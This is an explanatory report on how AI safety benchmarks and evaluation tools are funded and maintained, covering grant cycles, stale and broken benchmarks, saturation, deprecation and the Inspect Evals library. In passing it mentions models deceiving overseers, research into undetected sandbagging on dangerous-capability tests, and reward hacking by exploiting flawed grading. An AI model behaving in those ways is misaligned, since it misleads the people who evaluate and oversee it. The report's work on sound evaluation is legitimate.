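# Sustaining AI safety evaluation and monitoring infrastructure beyond short grant cycles

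## What AI safety evaluation infrastructure is and who pays for it

AI safety evaluation means testing AI systems for abilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or a readiness to deceive the people who oversee them. Evaluation infrastructure consists of the software, datasets, computing power, model access, trained staff and agreements with the companies that build the models. Philanthropic grants have paid for much of it, and nearly all of those grants have an end date.

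A grant from January 2024 shows how a benchmark can be funded without its upkeep. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, directed $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate, who paid consultants to write some 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The questions became the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* calls it the standard benchmark for researchers who try to make models unlearn such knowledge. The grant paid for writing the questions, but a grant for building a dataset leaves nobody with a salary to correct faulty questions, keep the code running as models change, answer users and decide when the test is no longer informative. Health donors faced the questions of whether such tools decay once a grant is spent, and which funding arrangements prevent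 it, decades before AI funders did.

### Evaluations, benchmarks, software and monitoring

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, run to learn about its risks. The term covers the test conditions, the tasks, the grading and how the evaluators report the result. The UK and US government AI safety institutes evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies deployed them.

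One part of that procedure is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or prompts with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Both institutes used Cybench, a set of cybersecurity puzzles that require breaking into a system in several steps. The hardest take people days.

Evaluation software gives tasks to a model and grades its replies. The UK institute's Inspect is a free, open-source framework that works with many benchmarks, so each team does not have to write its own software. Monitoring infrastructure tracks AI capabilities, incidents or deployed models over time. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI runs a public dashboard that charts how successive models score on selected benchmarks.

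### The cost of building and the cost of upkeep

Building a test is a one-off expense, though often a large one. Before publishing it, the developers have to design tasks, hire experts to write and check them, write the grading code, and measure how well people do on the same tasks so that a model's score can be interpreted.

Maintenance is the recurring work of fixing and updating a tool, answering users' questions, and retiring whatever no longer measures well. It lasts as long as anyone relies on the tool, and it grows with the number of users. Some of a benchmark's decline cannot be repaired, because leading systems score too high for it to distinguish them (saturation) or because its items leak into training data (contamination).

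Some small grants do pay for maintenance. Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, a public ledger of grants, lists $50,000 from three donors in October 2025 for Inspect Evals, a shared library of tests for the Inspect framework. It also lists $20,000 for three months of one person's programming on Inspect itself, and about $18,000 in "bridge funding" for TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inner workings of language models. Together, these grants total less than half of what the WMDP questions cost. The ledger covers only one funding programme, so it does not measure all spending on maintenance, but a bridge grant is a sign that regular income has run out or has not yet begun.

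### How a project grant runs

A project grant is money for a defined piece of work with an end date, usually within three years. At a conventional foundation such as the MacArthur Foundation, the applicant submits a proposal and a project budget, staff analyse them, the board sometimes has a say, and the two sides sign a grant agreement. The foundation then makes payments, the grantee submits progress reports, and the grant normally ends with a final report. MacArthur also asks applicants to describe the "potential sustainability" of their work, so before the first payment it has at least raised the question of what happens after the grant.

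Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, runs a lighter version. Its *Grantmaking Process* sets out five stages. A staff member first talks to a possible grantee and then investigates, which typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the grantee's time; a complex or multi-year commitment usually takes four to six months. Senior staff then decide, often within two weeks. A partner foundation does the legal checks and pays the grant. In 2024, the median wait for payment ranged from 22 days for an American nonprofit to 76 days for a university abroad. During the grant, the investigator asks for an update about every six months, but by default the funder requires no formal written report, even at the end. If the grant is eligible for renewal, the funder opens a new investigation as the end date approaches.

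Grantmakers can adjust a grant's terms. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) draws on two and a half years at Coefficient Giving and mentions lengthening or shortening a grant, changing its budget and making the second half conditional on milestones. A grantmaker could likewise add several years of upkeep to a benchmark grant.

Grantmakers lack time. Hazell roughly estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog), who leads one of Coefficient Giving's AI teams, gave several reasons in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) why groups that perform well can still be short of money. One is that staff cannot get to their renewal or expansion requests soon. For a maintainer with one salary to pay, such a delay could matter as much as a refusal.

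Coefficient Giving's most explicit account of how its grants end comes from its farm animal welfare programme. According to *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience*, the programme's standard grant lasts two years, and one-off project grants are "usually non-renewable". When the funder decides not to renew a renewable grant, it often pays for one more year at the same annual level to support a transition. If the AI teams work similarly, a benchmark funded as a one-off project is among the grants least likely to receive further money.

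Other kinds of income carry different terms.

| Kind of money | What it pays for | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | A defined piece of work | On the end date, unless the funder renews it |
| Core funding | An organisation's running costs, with no tie to one project | Usually on an end date too, but until then staff can spend it on upkeep |
| Contract | A product or service that the payer has specified and ordered | On delivery or at the end of the term |
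| Membership dues | A body that its members support jointly | When too many members leave |
| Fee | One use of a service, such as the audit of one model | After each job |
| Government budget line | A public body's work, year by year | When a government or legislature cuts it |

Maintenance fits poorly in the first row because it has no natural end. Core funding, dues and budget lines suit it better. Fees and contracts can also cover it if the seller includes it in the price.

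### Philanthropic money in 2026

Funding is growing very fast. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training newcomers to the field. It was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Evaluation accounts for only part of this. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, puts Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, second with an expected $350 million for the year, followed by the OpenAI Foundation with $250 million and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic with $100 million. More may come, though Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave depends on two AI companies going public.

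Manifund, a regranting platform, works on a far smaller scale. Donors contribute money, and individuals who know the field ("regrantors") grant it on their own judgement, sometimes within days. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the platform was seeking between $2 million and $5 million for 2026. The average grant over the life of the programme is about $15,000, enough to start a project or fund one for a few months.

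The largest grants last longer but are still time-limited. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. Both awards support the growth of a whole organisation, so they are closer to core funding than to project grants. Epoch AI's award is more than double what it received from the same funder in the previous four years. An organisation that grows this quickly will need a much larger renewal when its grant ends.

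What funders ask for matters as well as how much they give. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving, still under its old name, invited bids for work on capability evaluation, meaning tests of what AI systems are able to do. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* had three parts:

- New and harder benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The tasks had to bear on catastrophic risks, for example the automation of AI research or cyberattack, and would probably need to take leading human experts days or more.
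- Research on evaluation itself, such as how abilities grow with computing power, or whether a developer could train a model to do badly on a dangerous-capability test without anyone noticing.
- Better access for outside evaluators and better shared tools, including extensions to Inspect and methods by which a company could prove a test result without handing over its model.

The list did not include upkeep of tests already released. The nearest items were moving good existing evaluations into Inspect and making uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks. The omission is notable because the funder knew that tests it had funded earlier were quickly becoming too easy. Its first call for agent benchmarks, in November 2023, had produced tests that government institutes later used, including LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. By early 2025 one model had already matched or beaten people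 in two of LAB-Bench's five categories, and Open Philanthropy cited it as a benchmark at or near saturation. It responded by commissioning harder tests. That is a reasonable response to saturation, since repairs can't make an easy question hard, but it doesn't correct faulty answers, fix broken code or provide user support for the tests that people still run.

The call closed on 14 April 2025, and Open Philanthropy pointed later applicants to its general request for proposals on AI governance and policy. Hazell reports that by March 2026 the funder had paused that request too, partly to free staff to start new projects.

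### Companies and governments

AI companies test their own models and also pay others to do so. Some of their money has gone through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, describes the fund in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* as an initiative of more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* reports that the first administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum took over. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total in December 2025. The remaining money is for narrowly scoped research projects, so it is unlikely to pay for maintenance.

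The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has much more to spend. Its head of AI resilience, Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across four areas. One is the safety of AI models, where Zaremba sees a need for independent institutions to evaluate them.

Fees from AI companies are the newest source of funding for safety evaluation. In December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). Unlike project grants, fees can recur for as long as companies release models, but they also make evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*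 (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they choose.

Governments offer the longest funding horizon, at least in Britain. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year for the following four years, through 2029/30. The department describes the later sums as money to maintain current operations and treats all such figures as a guide. Even so, the four further years of planned funding are longer than either of the large Coefficient Giving awards. The institute also gives short-term grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports a £5 million programme that offers up to £200,000 per project.

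The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and depends on an annual budget line, which has no end date but can be cut every year. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) puts its allocation for fiscal 2026 at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the level as $11 million and reports a request to Congress for $28 million in fiscal 2027. The House's proposal at that date would have cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $725 million.

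### Sustainability, ownership and transition

These arrangements are all meant to secure sustainability. *The sustainability of health interventions implemented in Africa* (Nwaozuru, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) defines this as "the continued use of intervention components and activities" so that the people concerned keep getting the health benefits. For a programme or tool that began on a grant, this means that both its use and its benefits continue after the first funding ends. A benchmark on which every leading model gets nearly full marks yields little benefit, even if developers still quote it. The paper also describes sustainability as a process of adaptation and learning, so a tool can change and still be sustained. This suits tests that have to keep up with changing models.

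Institutional ownership means that a lasting body has the mandate, budget line and staff for a tool, and is accountable for it. A university that hosts a tool's web page does not meet this definition if the only person who can repair the code left when the grant ended. A transition is a planned handover of a programme from its first funder to another body. An extra year of funding can allow time for a transition, but another body must still be willing to take over the programme. Health researchers use the term institutionalization when the new body makes the programme's practices part of its own routines.

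Global health offers evidence on what happens when grants end, because donors have spent decades funding projects there that were meant to continue without them, and researchers have revisited some of those projects. In Ethiopia, a team returned to a programme for married girls four years after its funding ended and found 88% of the surveyed groups still active.

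## What happens to public safety benchmarks after publication

A handful of studies, most of them from 2026, are the nearest equivalent for AI safety benchmarks to the return visit in Ethiopia. They checked whether published tests still ran when downloaded, counted how many had gone without updates, or asked developers what they had done since publication. They found a great deal of neglect, though some of the apparent decay has little to do with money running out.

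### How many benchmarks are stale

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) provides the broadest count. This April 2026 catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks released since 2018 marks 137 GitHub code repositories (equal to 70% of the catalogue) and 96 Hugging Face datasets (49%) as stale.

The stale repository rate should be calculated only over benchmarks with a GitHub repository, and the stale dataset rate only over those with a Hugging Face dataset. Solanke gives neither total, so both rates are calculated over the whole catalogue. Unless every benchmark has both, the true rates are higher. In a smaller survey of 31 safety benchmarks, 27 had a public repository. If the same proportion held in the catalogue, about 170 of the 195 benchmarks would have one, and about 80% of those would be stale.

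The paper also doesn't define "stale". Solanke takes the counts from a separate workbook and gives no cut-off, such as six months or two years without a change. A short cut-off would count many finished projects as stale.

Even with a clear cut-off, staleness would show only that nobody had changed the files recently. People may still be using the benchmark, and its results may still be sound. A list of prompts can go years without needing a correction, and it has to stay the same for new models to be compared with old ones. Many stale benchmarks may also have few users. Solanke puts only seven of the 195 in the catalogue's "Popular" tier, and *SafetyPrompts*, a review of 144 open safety datasets, found that model developers and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of them. The number of heavily used benchmarks that are stale would be more useful, but Solanke does not report it.

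### Code that does not run

In *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), Chu, Shen and colleagues tried to run the code for 31 benchmarks published between November 2022 and November 2024. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads) and hallucination (falsehoods that a model presents as fact). Two doctoral researchers independently followed each repository's instructions and gave up after four hours if nothing worked. The team counted the better of the two results.

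Of the 31 benchmarks, 24 had public code. Of those, 12 ran as published, nine ran after repairs, and three never ran.

The most common faults were mismatched versions of software libraries and file paths that did not exist on the tester's machine. Versions often become mismatched because the libraries change after the benchmark is published and the benchmark is not updated. For example, version 1.0.0 of OpenAI's Python library, which programs use to send prompts to the company's models, replaced the old commands with new ones. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used the library and six had problems with it. Four relied on the old commands without recording which version they needed, and two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would work.

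One tester fixed this by rewriting the commands, and the other by adding code to make the old ones work. Both fixes worked, but two laboratories that did the same would be running slightly different tests under one name, and neither would necessarily mention its fix in a paper.

A wrong file path, on the other hand, is usually there from the day of release, so some of the breakage is unfinished work rather than decay. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's publication date and whether it ran, although their sample of about 30 benchmarks over two years is too small to rule one out. Benchmark authors had published a repository for 87% of their papers, against 44% for other papers on the same topics, and on average they updated their code about twice as often. Outsiders can also repair benchmark code, as contributors to the shared library Inspect Evals do.

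### Contamination and saturation

Working code doesn't help if models have already seen a benchmark's questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 89% test models on fixed, predefined data, which can leak into training sets.

Training on a published safety test can bias its results in either direction. A model that has memorised the answers to a hazardous biology test looks more dangerous than it is. The worse error is to overestimate a model's safety, which happens when the model has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a jailbreak test.

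SWE-bench Verified, a general test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, shows how contamination can build up. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected how much of the relevant code a model had seen in training. Keeping questions private helps prevent leaks, but it may not keep a test useful for longer. The private benchmarks in the study were about as saturated as the public ones, although only four were private.

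Saturation itself is harder to measure than it sounds. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the error one would expect by chance. If the two scores are s₁ and s₅ and the test has n questions, they calculate:

- expected error: E = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- relative gap: R = (s₁ − s₅) / E
- saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1, and 0.7 or more counts as high saturation. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a test of 400 questions, the expected error is about 7.5 percentage points, far more than the two-point gap, and the index is 0.93. With 10,000 questions, the same scores would give an index of about 0.70, because a longer test can detect smaller differences.

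Of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7. These are mostly general tests, so the proportion may differ for safety benchmarks. The count also depends heavily on dividing by √n instead of n in the formula, which keeps very large tests from dominating the results but makes every test look much less precise. With n, the 400-question example would score 0.24 and count as low. When the researchers switched to n, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

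A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Even so, 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. A benchmark can evidently stop separating the best models before a two-year grant ends.

### Changes in what counts as harm

A safety benchmark can also go out of date because people's behavior changes. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, a Carnegie Mellon study, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks. One mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy, which a benchmark of harmful content from a few years ago would probably miss. Another described trying to keep up with online communities that constantly invent ways around safety filters.

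Updating a test creates a different problem, as users of Perspective API discovered. This free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has scored text for toxicity since 2017, and researchers built it into several safety benchmarks. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded language change. But it did not let users stay on a particular version or give them a full record of its changes.

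*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened to RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that tests whether models continue a prompt with toxic text. When another team rescored its prompts with a later version of Perspective API, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a second benchmark. Anyone comparing an old published score with a new one could have mistaken a change in the scoring tool for a change in the models. Numbered versions of the tool would have prevented this, and Hartmann and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both recommend them.

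### Benchmarks without an owner

Perspective API will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool and will not offer direct help with migration (*Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*). Hartmann and colleagues found 61 papers that used the service to evaluate language models. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to reproduce those scores or apply the same measure to a new model. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts as a reference point.

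This happened because a very large company lost interest in a tool that others depended on, not because a grant ended. The company had made no plan for someone else to take over the tool. Such handovers are possible, as when Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, to the nonprofit consortium MLCommons in 2022.

Often the loss is less visible because the website stays up. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding checked in mid-2025 on three Chinese safety benchmarks that his newsletter had covered at their launch:

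- SuperCLUE-Safety had its last update in January 2024. The group behind it was still posting about its other benchmarks every week.
- Flames, from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had its last update in December 2023.
- The benchmark of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated think tank, had new results every quarter. Its scope had shrunk, however. The first round covered topics such as a model's appetite for power, while the one for early 2025 covered only hallucination.

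Ding thought "abandoned" was probably too harsh a word, because he might have missed some updates and companies can run some of these tests themselves. Still, the SuperCLUE group clearly had people available to maintain benchmarks, since it had them working on other ones.

### What five developers said about maintenance

The Carnegie Mellon interviews, held between November 2025 and January 2026, are the most direct evidence on why this happens. Only one of the five developers regularly updated their benchmark. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to.

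The benchmark developers knew about the problems. Several brought up leaked questions and saturation, even though the interviewers had tried to keep the conversation to changes in the meaning of harm. They generally attributed the lack of updates to weak incentives and the time and money required. One had intended to keep improving a benchmark but heard little back after putting it on Hugging Face and presenting it at a conference, and never learned whether anyone was using it. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that was hard to obtain.

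Those who worked in industry did maintain private safety tests. They described constantly changing these tests, which drew on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They did not use published benchmarks for this work. People using the internal tests would notice if the tests stopped being useful, and the company needed the results. Li and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks need similar feedback, perhaps through a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

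Five interviews can suggest what the reasons are, but they cannot show how often each one applies. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and social media, and people may describe their own work too favorably. The participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health. Developers of tests for cyberattack or biological weapons skills, which government institutes use, might get more feedback and have stronger reasons to keep working on them. Four of the five participants were working in industry when interviewed, so the study provides little evidence about academics whose grants have ended.

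### When a benchmark should end

There is a good case that most benchmarks should not last. If models improve quickly and questions leak, the money spent maintaining an old test might do more good if spent on a new one. The developer who did update regularly took roughly this view. He assumed that a prompt loses its value as soon as anyone publishes it, gave each dataset an estimated "expiration date", and treated building benchmarks as a recurring cost.

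Saturation can be good news. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if every leading model does well on a valid test, the models may have mastered the task. A saturated safety test may also still be useful as a minimum check, because a new model that failed it would be cause for concern.

But a benchmark that nobody looks after doesn't expire in any useful sense. It stays online, and people go on citing it. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, add that AI companies have little reason to drop a test that flatters their models. They propose seven grounds for deprecating a benchmark, which means telling people to stop using all or part of it for current and future models. Saturation and contamination are two of them. The others are:

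- **Statistical bias:** the mix of items lets a model score well without the skill, for example by always giving the most common answer.
- **Annotation errors:** too many of the answers are wrong. In the virology section of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, one team found errors in 57% of the questions it analysed.
- **Task obsolescence:** the task no longer matters or is effectively solved.
- **Invalidated assumptions:** the test rests on a simplification that no longer fits how people use AI.
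- **Semantic drift:** the meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

They offer these as flexible guidance without numerical thresholds, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to drop a particular benchmark. This is partly why they also want an appeals process.

Full deprecation retires the whole benchmark, while partial deprecation is in practice an update that removes or corrects the flawed parts. In either case, someone assesses the benchmark, publishes a report, and then notifies users. The report should give the reasons, a timetable, any replacement, and advice on how to read old results. Developers should plan for deprecation when they create the benchmark, including how they will archive it and whom users can contact.

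SWE-bench came close to a planned retirement. Reviewers rejected 68% of a sample of its tasks for vague instructions, unfair grading or other faults, and in 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up subset. Users therefore had a documented reason to switch and a replacement to use. Despite this good handover, SWE-bench Verified came to need replacing too. Besides the contamination described above, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

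Planned retirement and neglect can look the same on GitHub, since both leave a repository with no recent changes. The difference is a notice explaining why the test is no longer suitable. Writing one takes work that a developer whose money has run out may not do. San Joaquin and colleagues imagine a case in which a university group loses its funding a few months before a government safety institute asks it to withdraw a flawed chemistry benchmark. Nobody replies, so the institute eventually issues the notice itself. They suggest that public bodies such as the European Union's AI Office keep lists of deprecated benchmarks.

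### How much of the decay is due to short grants

Hartmann and colleagues argue that grant cycles are shorter than the time such tools need maintenance, and Chu and colleagues list short academic funding cycles as one reason code stays in poor condition. Both claims are plausible, but neither team tested its claim. None of these studies compared benchmarks with long and short funding, so nobody yet knows how much of the decay comes from grants ending, though it is possible to say where a longer grant would probably help.

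| Problem | What would counter it | Would a longer grant help? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken code | Small repairs whenever a library changes | Yes, if its terms cover maintenance |
| Contamination | New questions, or ones kept private | Partly, since new questions can leak too |
| Saturation | A harder test | Only if it pays for a replacement |
| Changes in what counts as harm | New examples and people to label them | Yes, where the data is available |
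| No owner | A lasting body that takes over | It delays the problem |

The evidence on academic incentives is somewhat better. Chu and colleagues found no significant link between how often developers updated a benchmark and how often other researchers cited it. Citations rose with the prominence of the benchmark's best-known author (a correlation of 0.71). The sample is small and correlations don't establish causes, but these figures suggest that a researcher would gain little career benefit from spending a month on repairs. A longer grant wouldn't change that unless it paid someone specifically to make the repairs.

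Fast progress in AI probably accounts for most of the saturation, and for some of the broken code, since companies keep changing the software researchers use to access their models. Fast progress also shortens how long any one test is worth maintaining. Two years of funding is enough for a benchmark that will be useful for 18 months, provided that some of the money is left for telling users when to stop using the benchmark.

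Short grants are one cause among several, and probably matter most for tests that could stay useful for years with modest upkeep. Perspective API and SuperCLUE-Safety show that organisations with continuing resources can also neglect a benchmark. The Chinese think tank's quarterly results are the closest example here of institutional ownership, but the testing still became narrower within about a year.

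## Inspect Evals: a shared evaluation library on short contracts

One way to deal with neglected benchmarks is to have a single team maintain many of them. The team behind Inspect Evals, a free software library, does this for more than 120 published tests. It has ported each test, or rewritten it to run on Inspect, the framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), so researchers can run it on any model without reviving the original authors' code. The library includes WMDP, so a team maintains a working copy of that benchmark even though the grant for its questions paid for no upkeep.

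The library began in May 2024 as a few examples for users of the framework. AISI, Canada's Vector Institute and the London organisation Arcadia Impact officially launched it that November. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire explained that organisations had been writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, so they duplicated work and nobody outside checked the results. The library grew from dozens of evaluations at launch to more than 90 by September 2025.

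Arcadia Impact, which manages Inspect Evals, says the library's users include AISI, the American institute CAISI, policy researchers at RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Some run a familiar benchmark to make sure they have set up a new model correctly before formal testing. Others use the library to check a surprising result, or adapt its tests for their own research. According to an AISI engineer, CAISI built its version of Cybench from the one in the library.

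### How a benchmark enters the library

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) gives the maintainers' account of the work. They chose benchmarks that other researchers cited, that still distinguished between the leading models and that filled gaps in the collection. Volunteers did much of the porting, in groups of five to ten engineers that each worked for five weeks under one project manager. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for the scoring and checks, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. Pairs of volunteers then checked each other's code on part of the data.

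Reviewers also read the logs to check that a person or a leading model could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look weak. A model can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the grading, which researchers call reward hacking.

The next step was to run a leading model on the new version and check whether its score came within 5% of the published one. It often didn't, because many authors leave out details such as the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Someone then had to work out whether the new code was wrong or the paper was incomplete.

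To limit costs, contributors often ran this check on only a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the questions. If a model gets half of 100 sampled questions right, the standard error is five percentage points, so a perfect port would miss a five-point target about a third of the time. A slightly faulty port would often pass.

Models also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next. Repeating each question reduces this noise but multiplies the cost. To decide how many repeats are worthwhile, the maintainers run a model ten times on 100 random questions and look for a number of repeats, K, that satisfies:

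E[σᵢ²] / K ≪ Var(x̄)

Here E[σᵢ²] is the average variance between attempts at the same question, and Var(x̄) is the variance between the questions' average scores. If these are 0.10 and 0.15, the first contributes two-thirds as much as the second with one attempt per question, but only about 7% as much with ten, so further repeats would add little.

### What breaks afterwards

Outside changes break ported benchmarks too. When Hugging Face moved to version 4.0.0 of its software, some evaluations stopped running. MATH lost its dataset of 12,500 competition problems when it was taken down after a copyright notice.

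Silent errors are worse than crashes because they don't alert the user. A changed dependency or badly configured tool can produce a plausible but wrong score, which could make a model look safer than it is in a test of dangerous abilities. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact collected feedback from users, including six people at AISI and two at CAISI. The feedback showed that users did not fully trust the library's versions and spent time on their own quality checks, the kind of duplicated work the library was supposed to end.

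Even a correct fix can cause problems if it changes a task's scores. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* therefore requires every task to have a version with a number and a letter. Users can tell from a change such as 1-C to 2-C that new results may not be comparable with old ones. Users of Perspective API never got such a warning. The Inspect Evals maintainers also have to repeat their manual tests after an update.

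The team aimed to respond to proposed code changes and bug reports within three days, and to follow-up messages about code changes within 24 hours. Prominent users sometimes sent urgent requests that needed attention within about a day, so the team tried to keep some time free for them.

The maintainers cannot fix some problems. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, used a fixed copy of the library to check whether the available evidence was enough to reconstruct a published result for each of 124 evaluations. It was not enough for 110 of them. Often the code was available, but the models' original answers or the grader's decisions were missing. New runs cannot replace those records, and the maintainers cannot recover them if the original authors did not keep them.

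The audit did not test whether the code runs, but it does offer some evidence about maintenance. Qin and Tong started with 129 evaluations and excluded only four for relying on outside files that could change without warning. This suggests the maintainers had dealt with that risk for nearly all of the collection.

### The autumn 2025 budget

AISI paid for development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. The volunteers kept adding evaluations, which then had to be maintained under the AISI contract. Arcadia Impact had worked under contract to AISI since January 2025. By autumn it had delivered work worth about £110,000 and had often also paid contractors from its own budget.

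Arcadia Impact expected £53,000 from AISI for September to November 2025. It had asked for enough to grow from 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff to 3.0, but got enough for 1.2. It attributed the cut to budget constraints and a new requirement to include 20% value-added tax in the contract.

The team calculated from past data that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet its response targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The 68-hour estimate left out urgent requests and any growth in demand. Arcadia Impact does not say what period these hours cover, but it is probably a week, since 1.2 full-time staff at 37.5 hours each would work 45 hours.

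Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on Manifund to make up the difference, as bridge funding to keep it going between one source of income and the next. It planned to use the time to find a wider range of funders. The table shows what the grant would change. The yearly figures are the three-month figures multiplied by four.

| | AISI contract alone | With the bridge grant |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for three months | £53,000 | about £90,000 |
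| Full-time equivalent staff | 1.2 | about 3.0 |
| Implied yearly budget | £212,000 | £360,000 |
| Implied yearly cost per full-time post | £177,000 | £120,000 |

The last row is odd because a post should not cost a third less when a donor helps pay for it. Tax and fixed management costs may explain part of the gap, but Arcadia Impact does not break the budget down, so £360,000 a year is only a rough estimate.

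At the exchange rate implied by the appeal, £360,000 is about $485,000, roughly two and a half times what it cost to write the WMDP questions. It works out to about £4,000 a year for each of the library's 90 evaluations, and about half a percent of AISI's annual budget of £66 million. AISI could probably have afforded the whole sum if it had made the library a higher priority.

Individual donors filled the gap within weeks. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a regranting budget. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. The appeal's page does not show who gave the other $20,000. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should give the library hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term.

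These numbers come from a funding appeal, so Arcadia Impact had an incentive to make the shortage sound serious. It warned that without the grant it would have to cut either engineering or management, and that cutting engineering would nearly stop most code reviews and bug fixes. But its own figures suggest that the team would still have had two-thirds of the hours it needed, so it would have fallen behind but could have done a good deal of work. The team asked users for the testimonials in the appeal, although it included every one it received.

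### The change of May 2026

The grant covered only the three months to November 2025, and the library was still running the following summer. By May 2026 it had more than 120 evaluations, made up of over 200 tasks. But the maintainers had concluded that they could not keep adding to a single package, an arrangement they call "not sustainable" in Inspect Evals' *About the Register*.

The reasons they give are software conflicts and the difficulty of reviewing submissions, not a lack of money. Evaluations need fixed versions of other software to produce stable results, but different evaluations need different versions, which clash when a user installs everything together. The maintainers also could not check every submission thoroughly without putting contributors off.

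Since 8 May 2026, anyone contributing a new evaluation has had to keep its code in their own repository. Inspect Evals lists the evaluation in a register that points to one exact version of the code, which users download and install separately. An update to one evaluation therefore can't break another. The maintainers still accept fixes to evaluations already in the library, and the *Technical Contribution Guide* tells contributors to expect a review in a couple of days.

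The register moves much of the future upkeep back to the authors, and most of the benchmark developers Li and colleagues interviewed had not updated their work since publication. Pointing to one exact version protects users from unexpected changes, but if an outside service changes or someone finds a wrong answer, the author still has to fix the problem and the register has to point to the new version.

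Quality control is lighter too. Automated checks confirm that the listed code exists, and an AI model reviews the code for security problems and the description for accuracy. The maintainers no longer require evaluations to meet their fuller standards, but they plan to show users how well each one meets them.

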